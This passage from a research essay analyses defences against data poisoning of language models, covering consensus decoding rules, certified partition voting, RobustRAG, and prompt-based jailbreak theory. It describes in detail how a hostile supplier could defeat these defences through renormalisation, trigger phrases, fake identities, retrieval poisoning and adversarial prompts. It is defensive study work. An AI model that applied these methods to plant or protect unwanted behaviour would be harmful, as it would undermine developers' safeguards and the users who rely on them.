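This exceeds one half when $1-a$ is smaller than $c$. If the hostile model gave the unwanted token 0.998 instead of 0.98, the result would be at least 0.96. Adding honest sources may lower $c$, but a single hostile model can still suppress the alternatives.

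Existing behaviours are especially vulnerable to this attack because honest training often makes them rarer without eliminating them, and a remaining probability of 0.05 is enough for an attacker to exploit. An invented brand name at the start of an answer is much harder to induce. If the honest model assigns it a probability of one in a hundred million, a hostile model that assigns it 0.98 raises it to only about one in two million, provided the honest model gives the alternatives at least as much probability as the hostile one does.

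Blocking a removal is easiest under the base-relative minimum, where a dataset on an unrelated subject may be enough. The developer could not tell the attacker from an honest supplier whose data did not cover the behaviour. Under the minimum rule, such a dataset cannot block the removal, so the attacker would have to use renormalisation. A developer who compared the source model with the base on the relevant prompts could then notice a jump from 0.30 to 0.98, unless it occurred only after a trigger phrase.

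Narang and colleagues themselves describe a deletion attack on the minimum rule, in which a supplier who knows the defence uses the veto to suppress something useful. In the example, this cuts the good token's probability from 0.50 to 0.04, while the base-relative minimum ignores a decrease in only one source. This protects only abilities the base model already has. If honest sources are teaching a new skill, one source model that stays at the base probabilities can block it under either rule.

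The minimum rule removes more of an existing behaviour, but it is also easier to manipulate here. Both are true because the rule lets a single source model lower a raw score, no matter who trained that model.

### What one honest source guarantees

The base-relative minimum limits how far hostile sources can raise a token, as long as at least one source is honest. The bound below is derived here, not quoted from Narang and colleagues.

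Suppose one source is honest, with model $h$, and all the others are hostile. The raw score is the value closest to the base probability $p_0(v)$ within the range of the source models' probabilities. Since $h(v)$ is in that range, the raw score lies between $p_0(v)$ and $h(v)$, whatever the hostile models do.

The remaining step is to limit the effect of renormalisation, using the total variation distance between the base and the honest model:

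$$\mathrm{TV}(p_0,h)=\frac12\sum_v|p_0(v)-h(v)|=1-\sum_v\min\bigl(p_0(v),h(v)\bigr).$$

This is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Since no raw score can be below the smaller of $p_0(v)$ and $h(v)$, the scores sum to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}(p_0,h)$. Dividing the highest possible raw score by the lowest possible sum gives

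$$\pi(v)\le\frac{\max\bigl(p_0(v),h(v)\bigr)}{1-\mathrm{TV}(p_0,h)},$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the token's final probability.

In the running example, the distance $\mathrm{TV}(p_0,h)$ is 0.25, so the unwanted token's probability can reach at most 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. This limit is a little too high because the calculation uses the token's highest possible score in the numerator but its lowest possible score in the sum. Using the highest score in both places changes the denominator to $1-\mathrm{TV}(p_0,h)+|p_0(v)-h(v)|$ and lowers the limit to 0.30, which is exactly what the rule outputs. An attacker reaches this tighter limit by putting all of the hostile model's probability on one token.

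The bound is never below the token's base probability, so it cannot guarantee that an existing behaviour becomes rarer. It also becomes looser when the honest model changes other tokens a lot. Suppose the base model gives the unwanted opening 0.30, "Sorry" 0.60 and "Unfortunately" 0.10, and the honest model gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. If a hostile model puts all its probability on the unwanted opening, the raw scores are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Renormalisation then raises the unwanted opening to 0.55, well above its probability under either the base or the honest model. This happens because the honest model not only made the unwanted opening rarer but also moved probability from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately", which left both with low raw scores.

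Small allowances also build up over a long answer. If the base and honest models are 0.05 apart in total variation at every step, the factor $1/(1-\mathrm{TV})$ is about 1.05 per token, which compounds to about 2.8 over 20 tokens and 170 over 100. The bound is most informative for the opening tokens, which often determine the rest of the answer.

The minimum rule has no comparable bound. With an honest model $h$ and a hostile model $a$, its raw scores sum to $1-\mathrm{TV}(h,a)$, and the attacker chooses $a$. In the example, the distance is 0.93 and the sum is 0.07. By moving the hostile model's probability onto one token, the attacker can push that token's final probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the honest model gives it nonzero probability. For the base-relative minimum, the relevant distance is between the base and the honest model, and a hostile source controls neither.

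### Quorums and how many sources they need

Under either rule, a single source can block a change that all the others support. Narang and colleagues replace unanimity with a quorum, so the rule follows a change if $q$ of the $m$ sources support it.

The plain quorum gives each token the $q$-th highest probability among the $m$ source models and then renormalises. Setting $q=m$ gives the minimum rule, and setting $q=1$ gives each token its highest probability before renormalising. The base-relative quorum uses each source model's change from the base probability. If at least $q$ source models raise a token, the rule applies the $q$-th largest increase, and if at least $q$ lower it, the $q$-th largest decrease. Otherwise the token keeps its base probability. Here $q$ must be more than half of $m$, because otherwise $q$ models could raise a token while $q$ others lower it.

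For both forms, Narang and colleagues suggest a quorum larger than the number of sources behind any single unwanted behaviour, but no larger than the number that teach the wanted one. However, the two forms differ in how many sources it takes to lower a token's probability. Under the plain quorum, the $q$-th highest probability falls below a given level once $m-q+1$ of the $m$ source models are below it. Under the base-relative quorum, $q$ source models must lower the token's probability. With four sources and a quorum of three, lowering a token's probability takes two sources under the plain form and three under the base-relative form, while raising it takes three under both.

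These counts determine how many hostile sources an attack needs. The table gives the general formula, with the number for $m=4$ and $q=3$ in brackets.

| Effect on the raw score | Plain quorum | Base-relative quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a token that no honest source has raised | $q$ (3) | $q$ (3) |
| Delete a wanted token that the base model already produces | $m-q+1$ (2) | $q$ (3) |
| Block a removal that all honest sources support | $q$ (3) | $m-q+1$ (2) |
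| Block a new skill that all honest sources teach | $m-q+1$ (2) | $m-q+1$ (2) |

The plain quorum is weaker than the number of hostile sources needed to lift a token suggests, because an attacker can lower the alternatives instead, and renormalisation then raises the unwanted token's probability. The next table shows that token's final probability in the running example with four sources. Each honest model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, and each hostile model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

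| Hostile sources out of four | Minimum rule | Plain quorum of three | Base-relative minimum | Base-relative quorum of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Against one hostile source, a quorum of three is clearly better than unanimity because it removes the unwanted token as thoroughly as if all four sources were honest. With two hostile sources, the renormalisation attack defeats the plain quorum, while the base-relative quorum returns to the base probabilities. With three, both quorums reproduce the hostile models' output, which also happens in Narang and colleagues' measurements. The base-relative minimum keeps the token's probability at 0.30 even then, but it can lower that probability only when all four sources do.

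Narang and colleagues use one threshold for both directions. A developer could instead require $u$ sources to raise a token and $d$ to lower it, as long as $u+d>m$. Their two quorum rules are special cases of this. The base-relative form sets both thresholds to $q$, and the plain form sets $u=q$ and $d=m-q+1$, the smallest $d$ that avoids a conflict.

Separate thresholds help when few sources cover a behaviour. Suppose three of six sources discourage a dangerous answer and the other three have no data on it. A base-relative quorum of four leaves the answer at its base probability. Keeping $u=4$ but setting $d=3$ allows the removal, but three hostile sources could then also delete a safety warning, or lower every alternative to an unwanted answer. Lowering $d$ makes both good and bad removals easier, so a low $d$ makes most sense where losing a useful output would do less harm than keeping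 a harmful one. If all honest sources support the right changes and at most $f$ sources are hostile, any threshold from $f+1$ to $m-f$ works in both directions. Such a threshold exists only if the hostile sources are a minority.

### One supplier posing as several

These counts assume that each source belongs to a different person. Someone who controls one source out of four cannot defeat a quorum of three, but by signing up under two more names, they would control three out of six. If the developer keeps the quorum at three, the attacker can then lift any token under the plain form. Raising the quorum to four prevents that, but three hostile sources can still block a removal under the base-relative form and delete a wanted token under the plain form.

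As Narang and colleagues point out, preventing this requires reliable information about where the data came from. The decoding rule cannot distinguish two models trained by one attacker from two trained by independent suppliers who happen to agree, so a developer would have to check ownership, contracts and how each dataset was made. Requiring every dataset to teach the wanted skill makes the attacker do more work, though probably not much more if a model can generate the examples.

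The base-relative minimum is less vulnerable to false identities when an attacker wants to raise a token's probability, because one honest source keeps the bound in force however many fake sources there are. To block a removal, the attacker needs only one identity, so extra ones are unnecessary.

Honest suppliers may also be less independent than they look. If several of them use the same model to generate their data, and the developer also fine-tunes from that model, subliminal learning could give all the source models the same trait. The rule would then treat that trait as a shared skill, even though nobody had coordinated.

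Narang and colleagues' semantic smoothing relaxes the rules further, which gives an attacker another method of attack. It allows different words with similar meanings to support one another. At each step, every source model drafts a few short continuations, and an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, measures how similar they are. When a continuation from one model resembles one from another, its first token gains probability in the other model's distribution. Narang and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose continuations that the embedding model places close together. A hostile source could use this to raise the probability of its own token in the honest model's distribution before the rule is applied to check for agreement. The one-honest-source bound would then apply to this altered distribution.

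### Certified votes against poisoned examples

Other defences measure an attack by the number of poisoned examples rather than the number of hostile suppliers. Deep Partition Aggregation, an older method for classification, splits a training set into separate shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. Each altered example belongs to one shard, so it can change at most one vote, and the winning margin shows how many altered examples the result can withstand. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this to text by having the models vote on each next token.

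Stability guarantees that an attacker who alters up to a given number of examples cannot change the output. Validity guarantees that such an attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output, which is often what matters, since most changes of wording are harmless. The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm calculates the validity guarantee by finding the fewest votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. It moves votes from the leading token to the target. If the leader drops level with the runner-up, it takes votes from both, and so on until the target is ahead.

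Suppose 20 models vote on how to begin a reply to a dangerous request, and 15 vote for "Sorry", four for "Unfortunately" and one for "I". An attacker must change six votes to make "Unfortunately" win, but eight to make "Sure" win, because "Sure" starts with no votes. The validity guarantee for "Sure" is therefore stronger than the stability guarantee for "Sorry".

Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The median test case had a certified budget of 249 altered examples, or 0.5% of the data, against a theoretical maximum of 250. The ensemble picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with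 0.3 seconds for one model.

The guarantees were weaker for models trained on human preferences with only 20 shards. An attacker who altered one example could not force the first token of the unsafe reply on any test prompt. With nine altered examples, that guarantee held for 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. The reported figures of over 90% come from a certificate for batches of 100 prompts, where the attacker's limited number of altered examples has to cover the whole batch.

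In a test with an actual attack, about 10% of the preference data was poisoned so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a company, a politician or a political topic. For one model and target, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. The certificate does not explain this encouraging result, because the amount of poison far exceeded the certified budgets. Each ensemble member also trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so some of the protection may come from shorter training, which leaves the members closer to their starting point.

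A hostile supplier is also a different threat. A budget of 249 examples is of little use if one of four suppliers provides 12,500 poisoned ones and the developer spreads them across all the shards. Keeping each supplier's data in its own shard would fix this, since even a fully corrupted dataset could then change only one vote. A unanimous vote of four could withstand one hostile source. Voting would also stop the renormalisation attack, because a hostile model at 0.98 has the same single vote as an honest one at 0.75. But voting discards the probabilities, which the consensus rules use to keep the output varied.

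Voting does not remove unwanted behaviours the base model already has, and a certificate can even make them look secure. If the base model already prefers an unwanted token and fine-tuning does not change that, every shard's model votes for it and the stability certificate is as strong as it can be. Corrective changes to the certified number of examples then cannot alter the output either. In experiments on five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker found stronger guarantees later in the answers. They attribute this to models falling into standard refusals, and add that having little data per shard amplifies the effect. Refusal was a desirable habit in that case, but models could agree just as firmly on an undesirable one.

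### Falling back to an answer without retrieval

RobustRAG applies a fallback to text that a model reads when it answers, without fine-tuning. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider systems that search for relevant passages and add them to the prompt. An attacker who publishes a web page may get it into the search results and so influence the answer. The model is the same throughout, and the sources here are the retrieved passages.

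One version of RobustRAG works on next-token probabilities. It divides the passages into separate groups and has the model predict the next token once for each group, leaving out groups for which the model would probably reply "I don't know". It then adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. If the gap between the two highest totals is larger than a threshold $\eta$, the rule picks the token with the highest total. Otherwise it picks the token that the model predicts without any passages.

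Adding up probabilities gives no group a veto, just as averaging gives none to a source model. But RobustRAG always picks a single token instead of sampling, so a hostile passage has no effect at a step unless it changes the outcome of the comparison. Each passage can also add at most 1 to any token's total. Suppose that every passage forms its own group, one is hostile, and the leading token is ahead by $\delta$ on the honest passages alone. The leader then always wins if $\delta$ is above $1+\eta$. If $\delta$ is between $1-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, the attacker may be able to force the fallback but cannot insert a token of their own. If $\delta$ is below $1-\eta$, they may be able to insert one.

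The middle range corresponds to blocking a removal under the base-relative minimum. The attacker can sometimes cancel what the honest passages contributed and bring back the model's own answer. This is harmless if that answer is good, but it also restores any false belief the passages would have corrected. Xiang and colleagues treat the model's prior knowledge as unavailable or unreliable when they define the problem. They use the fallback mainly for long answers, where many tokens can be predicted from the sentence so far, and set $\eta$ to zero for short ones.

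Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent events, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions against any attack within the permitted budget, while ordinary retrieval offered no guarantee. Most of their evaluation assumes few hostile passages, typically one in ten, and the method needs more useful passages than hostile ones. Those conditions are plausible for a search engine with many independent results, but a developer with three or four data suppliers can tolerate far fewer hostile ones.

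### An attacker who only writes the prompt

None of these source counts protects against a person who leaves the training data alone and looks for a prompt that brings out an existing behaviour. Ghitu and Wicker state that their certificates do not cover prompt-based attacks, and the consensus rules do not address them either. On a prompt unlike anything in the sources' datasets, every rule described here may return something close to the base model's answer.

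A theoretical argument suggests that such prompts will usually exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output distribution $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ may be tiny, so that the model rarely misbehaves without prompting. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues in the manner that best fits the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt $s$ are

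$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence that is more typical of the bad component multiplies these odds, raising them further. If each sentence adds an average of one nat, the natural unit of log-probability, to the log-odds, a component with a weight of one in a thousand reaches even odds after about seven sentences. A weight of one in a million takes about 14, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed.

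Wolf and colleagues conclude that a process that reduces a behaviour without removing it is not safe against hostile prompts. They extend the result, in some cases with further assumptions, to models with a protective instruction at the start, to conversations with short messages, and to systems that generate several answers and choose the best-behaved one.

Almost every language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so requiring a nonzero weight excludes very little. The argument depends much more on the two components remaining distinguishable. However long the text already is, each new sentence from the bad component must, on average, be more likely under that component than under the good one by at least a fixed amount. The bad component must also keep producing bad text. Training a model to recover after a harmful opening might break these conditions, because even a long run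 of bad text would no longer predict a bad continuation.

The theorem also covers only what prompts exist, not how often ordinary users would write them or whether a separate filter would catch them. Real models limit prompt length, although that limit would hardly matter at the rates in the example above. Wolf and colleagues support their assumptions with experiments on LLaMA models, whose output moved closer to a badly behaved component as the prompts grew longer.

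When the source models disagree, the base-relative minimum returns the base model's probabilities for the attacker's prompt, even if they make the unwanted token likely. The minimum rule may lower that token's probability, but a longer prompt could make up for the reduction if Wolf and colleagues' assumptions also hold for the combined output. They may not hold, because they describe a single model's distribution, and a rule that combines several models may produce a distribution with a different structure.

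A prompt writer who works with a hostile source can also use a trigger phrase to set off the renormalisation attack. The base-relative minimum still bounds the damage if one source is honest, but the bound depends on the base and honest models' probabilities after that prompt. If the prompt raises the unwanted token's probability to 0.90 in the base model, the bound is at least 0.90.

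## What the consensus experiments measured

In the experiments of Narang and colleagues, all or most of the source models learn the same useful habit or skill, and some also learn an unwanted behaviour. The researchers then measure how much of each remains under a decoding rule. For comparison, they fine-tune one model on all the data (pooled training) and average the source models' weight changes into a single model (merging). They fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many weights are added.

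In most of these experiments, the base model almost never showed the unwanted behaviour, so a rule that fell back to the base model also removed the behaviour. The exception was a harmless behaviour. When asked for its favourite animal, the base model named the eagle in about a fifth of its answers.

### Prefixes and jokes

The simplest test used two source models, both fine-tuned from the open model Qwen3-8B. Both learned to end every answer with a line starting with "Joke:". Each also learned to open with its own prefix, such as "Eagle:" or "Topaz:", which stood in for an unwanted behaviour. The minimum rule kept the joke line in 305 of 320 answers to 32 everyday prompts and produced no prefixes. In a matched sample of 128 answers, the base model wrote neither jokes nor prefixes.

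Such a prefix is about the easiest introduced behaviour to remove, because the other source model gives it almost no probability. With eight sources, each with its own prefix, the minimum rule still kept the joke in 117 of 128 answers, even though each added source could lower the joke's score. This surprised Narang and colleagues. They found that the models least inclined to add a joke mostly spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on ending the answer, so the joke was still the most likely continuation after renormalisation.

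Two variations reduced agreement between the sources. In one, the experimenters deleted the joke line from one of four datasets. Both unanimous rules then lost the joke, while a quorum of three kept it in 104 of 128 answers. In the other, one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". The minimum rule kept either marker in 5 of 128 answers. Semantic smoothing raised this to 111, again with no prefixes. The July version of the paper gives 109 for the smoothed minimum, with one prefix, and 77 for a smoothed base-relative minimum, with none.

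The smoothing result comes from an easy case. When a continuation starts with a label, the software keeps only the label before comparing it with another continuation, so the embedding model only had to match "joke" with "humor". If two suppliers taught the same skill in ordinary prose, their differences would be harder to match. Smoothing is also slow. In the July pilot, 128 answers took over three hours on two A100 graphics processors.

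### Animal preferences

The next experiment uses subliminal learning, again with Qwen3-8B. One source model trained on number sequences that the base model wrote under a hidden instruction to prefer pandas, and the other on sequences written under an instruction to prefer eagles. Both also trained on joke examples. The table shows how often the models named each animal when asked ten questions about their favourite animal. The student is the model trained on the rule's output.

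| | Base model | Base-relative minimum | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 92/2,000 (4.6%) | 86/2,000 (4.3%) | 103/2,000 (5.2%) |
| Eagle | 357/1,800 (19.8%) | 385/1,800 (21.4%) | 352/1,800 (19.6%) |
| Reported cost | – | 1.56 points | 0.55 points |

The reported excess is the sum of the two animals' increases over their base rates, with decreases counted as zero. Under the base-relative minimum, pandas became slightly rarer, so the whole excess comes from eagles, which rose by 28 answers in 1,800, or 1.56 percentage points.

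A score of 1.56 points is small, but the model still named the eagle in more than one answer in five. For a harmless preference that is a good result, since the aim was to undo what the sources had added. If the behaviour were dangerous advice, a system with the same score would give it in 21% of its answers. The measure also doesn't distinguish between eliminating eagles altogether and leaving them at 19.8%, since both would score zero.

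Counting only increases also biases the measure upward. Even if a method reproduces the base model perfectly, its measured rates will differ from the base rates by chance, and only the upward differences count. With samples of this size and independent answers, a perfect copy would average about 0.8 points on this measure. The student's 0.55 is below that, and the rule's 1.56 comes from a rise in eagles of little more than one standard error, so neither figure is good evidence that any of the sources' influence remained. Reporting the absolute rate and the signed change from the base would avoid both problems.

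Even a real rise in how often a student names eagles might not come from the hidden preference. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on neutral data and tracked how likely each was to name various animals. The probability of naming an animal varied more during training if it started high. An animal with a base rate of 20% would therefore tend to drift more than one with a rate of 5%, even without a hidden signal. They also found that data from a model that loved an animal sometimes made the student *less* likely to name it, often when the base probability was high. A source's effect on an existing behaviour may therefore be harder to predict than its effect on a rare one.

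The strength of the hidden signal also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for eagles transfers strongly to Qwen2.5-7B at rank 64 but only weakly at rank 8, the rank used in the panda and eagle experiment. The best rank may be different for Qwen3-8B. The same paper found that the random seed used to generate the number sequences affected transfer much more than the training seed, so it repeated most experiments with six data seeds. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from prompted preferences in only one of four models. Narang and colleagues used one dataset for each animal, so another draw might have tested the rule much harder, or hardly at all.

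Base rates also vary between set-ups that are meant to be the same. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B but found a higher initial preference for dragons. An experiment on existing behaviours would need to measure its own base rate.

### Bad medical advice from five sources out of six

The medical experiments are closer to what a developer would worry about. In the first, six source models start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five train on separate portions of a dataset of bad medical advice, and the sixth trains on an equal amount of good advice. Joke examples make up about 30% of the two datasets these portions come from.

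Each method then generated 20 answers to each of 16 medical prompts and five answers to each of 64 non-medical prompts. GPT-5-mini judged the answers. Medical advice counted as bad if it urged or enabled an action that could plausibly cause harm. A non-medical answer counted as a broad failure if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Each count in the table is out of 320.

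| Model or rule | Bad medical answers | Broad failures | Medical answers with a joke line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Base-relative minimum | 5 | 2 | 251 |
| Minimum rule | 22 | 5 | 257 |
| Pooled training | 28 | 8 | 280 |
| Merged model | 43 | 19 | 268 |

The base-relative minimum kept nearly as many jokes as the minimum rule, and its rate of bad advice stayed close to the base model's. One good source in six was enough to keep the rate there, as expected from the bound for a single honest source.

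The minimum rule gave bad advice about seven times as often as the base, even though the good source could lower a token's raw score just as the others could. This is probably because the five models trained on bad advice lower the raw scores of sensible alternatives, and renormalisation then raises the probability of bad advice. This happened without any deliberate attempt to exploit the rule, so the weakness does not depend on a clever attacker.

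The base-relative minimum did well here because the base model it fell back to gave bad advice only about 1% of the time. Had the base done so in 20% of its answers, returning to it would have left about 64 bad answers out of 320, even though the positive excess would have been near zero. The experiment cannot show whether the rule would have lowered such a rate, because the rule removes a behaviour only when every source makes it less likely, and by design five of the six sources made bad advice more likely.

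Sixteen medical prompts are also a small sample. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong career advice and measured misalignment separately for 44 questions. The rates differed greatly between questions, so repeated answers to one question add less information than answers to new questions. If two answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, 320 answers to 16 prompts would give only about as much information as 48 independent answers. The difference between 3 and 5 bad answers could easily be due to chance.

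Narang and colleagues also tried Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling, which can decline to answer. Only two of its medical answers were bad, but it returned just 89 of the 320 requested.

### Classifying requests with one, two or three bad sources

Most experiments so far measure the benefit by checking for a joke line, which doesn't test whether a rule preserves a useful skill. The October version adds a more practical task based on MASSIVE, a public dataset of requests labelled by what the user wants. Six source models, again trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learn this task from the same 1,122 examples. They also train on the same 7,049 medical prompts, with bad answers for three models and good answers for the other three.

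Before fine-tuning, the base model classified 237 of 360 test requests correctly (66%) and gave bad advice in 1 of 80 medical answers. On their own, the three bad source models each gave bad advice in 39 to 46 of 80 answers, and the three good ones each did so in 2 to 5. Narang and colleagues then combined four models at a time and varied how many were bad. The table shows how many of the 80 medical answers were bad.

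| Rule or training method | One bad source of four | Two bad | Three bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-relative minimum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Merged model | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Pooled training | 17 | 19 | 34 |

All of these methods classified between 85% and 88% of the requests correctly, so how well they learned the task does not explain the large differences in bad advice. The base-relative minimum in this experiment compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities, which leaves its raw scores the same.

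The counts follow the same pattern as the previous section's arithmetic for hostile sources. Under the minimum rule, one bad source did much of the damage, and three did no more damage than two. The plain quorum was the best method with one bad source, matched the minimum rule with two, and was the worst with three.

With three bad sources, the rate of bad advice was 32.5 percentage points lower under the base-relative minimum than in the merged model, with a 95% interval from 18.75 to 47.5. The reduction relative to pooled training was larger. These differences are convincing for these models, but the intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would change with new datasets.

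Returning to the base model also hurts performance when the base model is bad at the task. Narang and colleagues used a stricter score that required getting both the user's aim and every detail of the request right, such as a time or place. The base model met this standard for 30% of requests. With three bad medical sources, the minimum rule met it for 64% and the base-relative minimum for 59%. With one bad source, the minimum rule still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

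The experimenters produced the three bad sources by training on one dataset three times with different random seeds, and produced the three good ones the same way. This makes the test of the quorum harsh, since the bad models agree more than models from independent suppliers probably would. It also makes the skill easier to preserve, because every model learned it from the same 1,122 examples. Models from suppliers who collected and labelled their own requests would agree less, so the base-relative minimum would return to the base more often.

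Each method also gave 320 answers to broader questions, some about health. The base-relative minimum produced 3 to 5 misaligned answers in each panel, compared with 12 to 34 for merging and pooled training. Under the quorum, the count rose from 3 with one bad source to 41 with three. The base model's count was low, but 184 of its 320 answers hit the length limit, so that count is a poor guide to its true rate.

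### Students trained on the rule's output

In most tests, the student's results were close to the rule's. In the prefix experiment, the student kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers and wrote no prefixes. In the three MASSIVE panels, students gave 4, 3 and 2 bad medical answers out of 80, compared with the rule's 3, 4 and 3. In the animal experiment, the student's eagle rate was almost the same as the base model's, so the extra stage of training did not remove the existing preference.

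The experiment with five bad medical sources went less well. Bad medical answers rose from 5 of 320 under the base-relative minimum to 12 for its student, four times the base model's count. The joke line fell from 251 answers to 203. Narang and colleagues caution that the two evaluations used somewhat different software and model versions, so training the student may not be the only cause. With 16 prompts, chance could also explain much of the gap. Subliminal learning could have contributed too, because models trained on bad advice helped generate the student's training text and all of them share the student's base. Broad failures fell from 2 to 1, so a developer who tested only on general questions would have missed the increase in bad medical advice.

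A student can also strengthen a habit. In the quorum experiment, where one of four sources lacked the joke, the student kept the joke in 115 of 128 answers, while the rule that generated its training text kept it in 104. Measuring the rule's output therefore doesn't replace measuring the student's. Narang and colleagues tried several student seeds only for semantic smoothing, where each of the three students kept a marker in 110 of 128 answers.

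### Models behind an API

The last set of tests involves no fine-tuning. The source models are copies of one commercial model with different hidden instructions. One instruction gives the model a mild preference for pandas, and the other gives it a mild preference for eagles. Both also ask for a joke line, except on the animal questions. Narang and colleagues ran these tests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and with Kimi K2.6, through APIs that return probabilities for only the most likely next tokens.

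On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the two hidden instructions on their own raised the rate of animal answers 74.5 and 64 percentage points above the base model's rate. The base-relative minimum reduced this excess to 2.3 points and kept the joke in 76 of 80 answers. On K2.6, the excess fell from 41 and 33.5 points to 1.5, and every answer kept the joke. The rules can therefore work without access to a model's weights, at least for simple preferences.

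The token lists are short, so the source models sometimes have no candidate in common, and the software then returns no answer. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, this happened on 61 of 200 animal questions under the minimum rule and on 20 under the base-relative minimum. In early trials on that model with a more strongly worded preference, the minimum rule failed on three quarters of the questions, so Narang and colleagues weakened the wording until it failed on about a tenth. The sources' preferences in these tests are therefore much weaker than those a hostile supplier would use. The base models almost never named either animal, so the tests provide little evidence on whether the rules can recover or lower an existing rate.

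### An experiment on a frequent existing behaviour

Narang and colleagues ran no experiment aimed at removing an unwanted behaviour that the base model often shows, and they acknowledge that none of their experiments used a source adapted to the rule. One experiment could address both gaps.

The test would need a base model with a known and adjustable rate of misbehaviour. The experimenters could fine-tune an instruction-tuned model to agree with users' false claims in 5%, 20% or 50% of its answers, and treat each version as a base model. A planted habit may be easier to remove than one learned in pre-training, so they should repeat the test on a natural behaviour, such as the frequent deception that Domingues and colleagues measured. They should also plant a useful habit at the same rates, such as advising users to see a doctor. If a rule suppresses that habit too, it may only be deleting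 whatever the sources disagree about.

Four sources would then teach the same practical task from separately collected examples. Some would also include corrections of the unwanted behaviour, and the rest would include unrelated text of the same length. Varying the number of corrective sources from zero to four would test how many each rule needs before the unwanted token's raw score falls. The predicted numbers are one for the minimum rule, two for the plain quorum of three, three for the base-relative quorum, and four for the base-relative minimum.

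The rate in finished answers might not follow these counts, because source models can choose different replacement words or depart from the bad answer at different points. The experimenters could measure this effect by running the test with four corrective sources twice, once with corrections in a common wording and once with corrections the suppliers wrote independently. If only the common wording works, a developer would have to coordinate the suppliers, which would make their agreement less informative.

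The second part would replace one of four corrective sources with a hostile one. The attacker would know the rule and the base model but not the honest suppliers' data. They could train imitations of the honest source models, combine them with a hostile model, and search for the dataset that produces the most unwanted answers. In separate runs, the attacker should try to block the correction, raise the behaviour above its base rate, and delete the useful habit. If the earlier arithmetic is right, unrelated data will block the correction under the base-relative minimum, and a very confident hostile model will defeat the minimum rule through renormalisation. Either form of quorum should withstand one hostile source. The experimenters should run each attack with and without a trigger phrase.

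To judge the results, readers would need the absolute rate for the base model, every source model, each decoding rule and its student, and the signed changes between them. Four hundred prompts with five answers each would be far better than 16 prompts with more answers. With the same assumed correlation of 0.3, those 2,000 answers would be as informative as about 900 independent ones, and a measured rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Some prompts should try to elicit the behaviour, because a correction that works only on ordinary questions would not hinder an attacker who writes the prompts.

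The whole procedure should use several random seeds, both for generating the data and for training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the spread over five seeds in its experiments with bad medical advice, and five would be a reasonable minimum here. Training the honest source models would take fairly little compute, since each needs only a small adapter. The attacker's search would take much more, because testing each candidate dataset means training another source model and running it together with all the others.

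## Staying close to a separate trusted model

If the base model already gives bad advice, a developer can have the decoding rule fall back to a separate model that doesn't. This separate model, trusted in some respect, is called an anchor model. A more capable model still supplies most of the text, but the rule limits how far the final probabilities may move from the anchor's. If the capable model gives dangerous advice in 30% of its answers and the anchor does so in 1%, a tight limit keeps the output near 1%.

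Most work on such rules comes from research on copyright. A model that has memorised a novel can reproduce long stretches of it. A model that never saw the novel is a natural choice of trusted model, because it has almost no chance of producing a passage from it word for word. Copying differs in this way from bad advice or deception, because almost any model will sometimes give bad advice.

### Near access-freeness

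To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the copier had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a mathematical definition on these two requirements. For each protected work $C$, let $\mathrm{safe}_C$ be a model that had no access to $C$ in training. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every protected work $C$,

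$$\Delta\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mathrm{safe}_C(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\le k,$$

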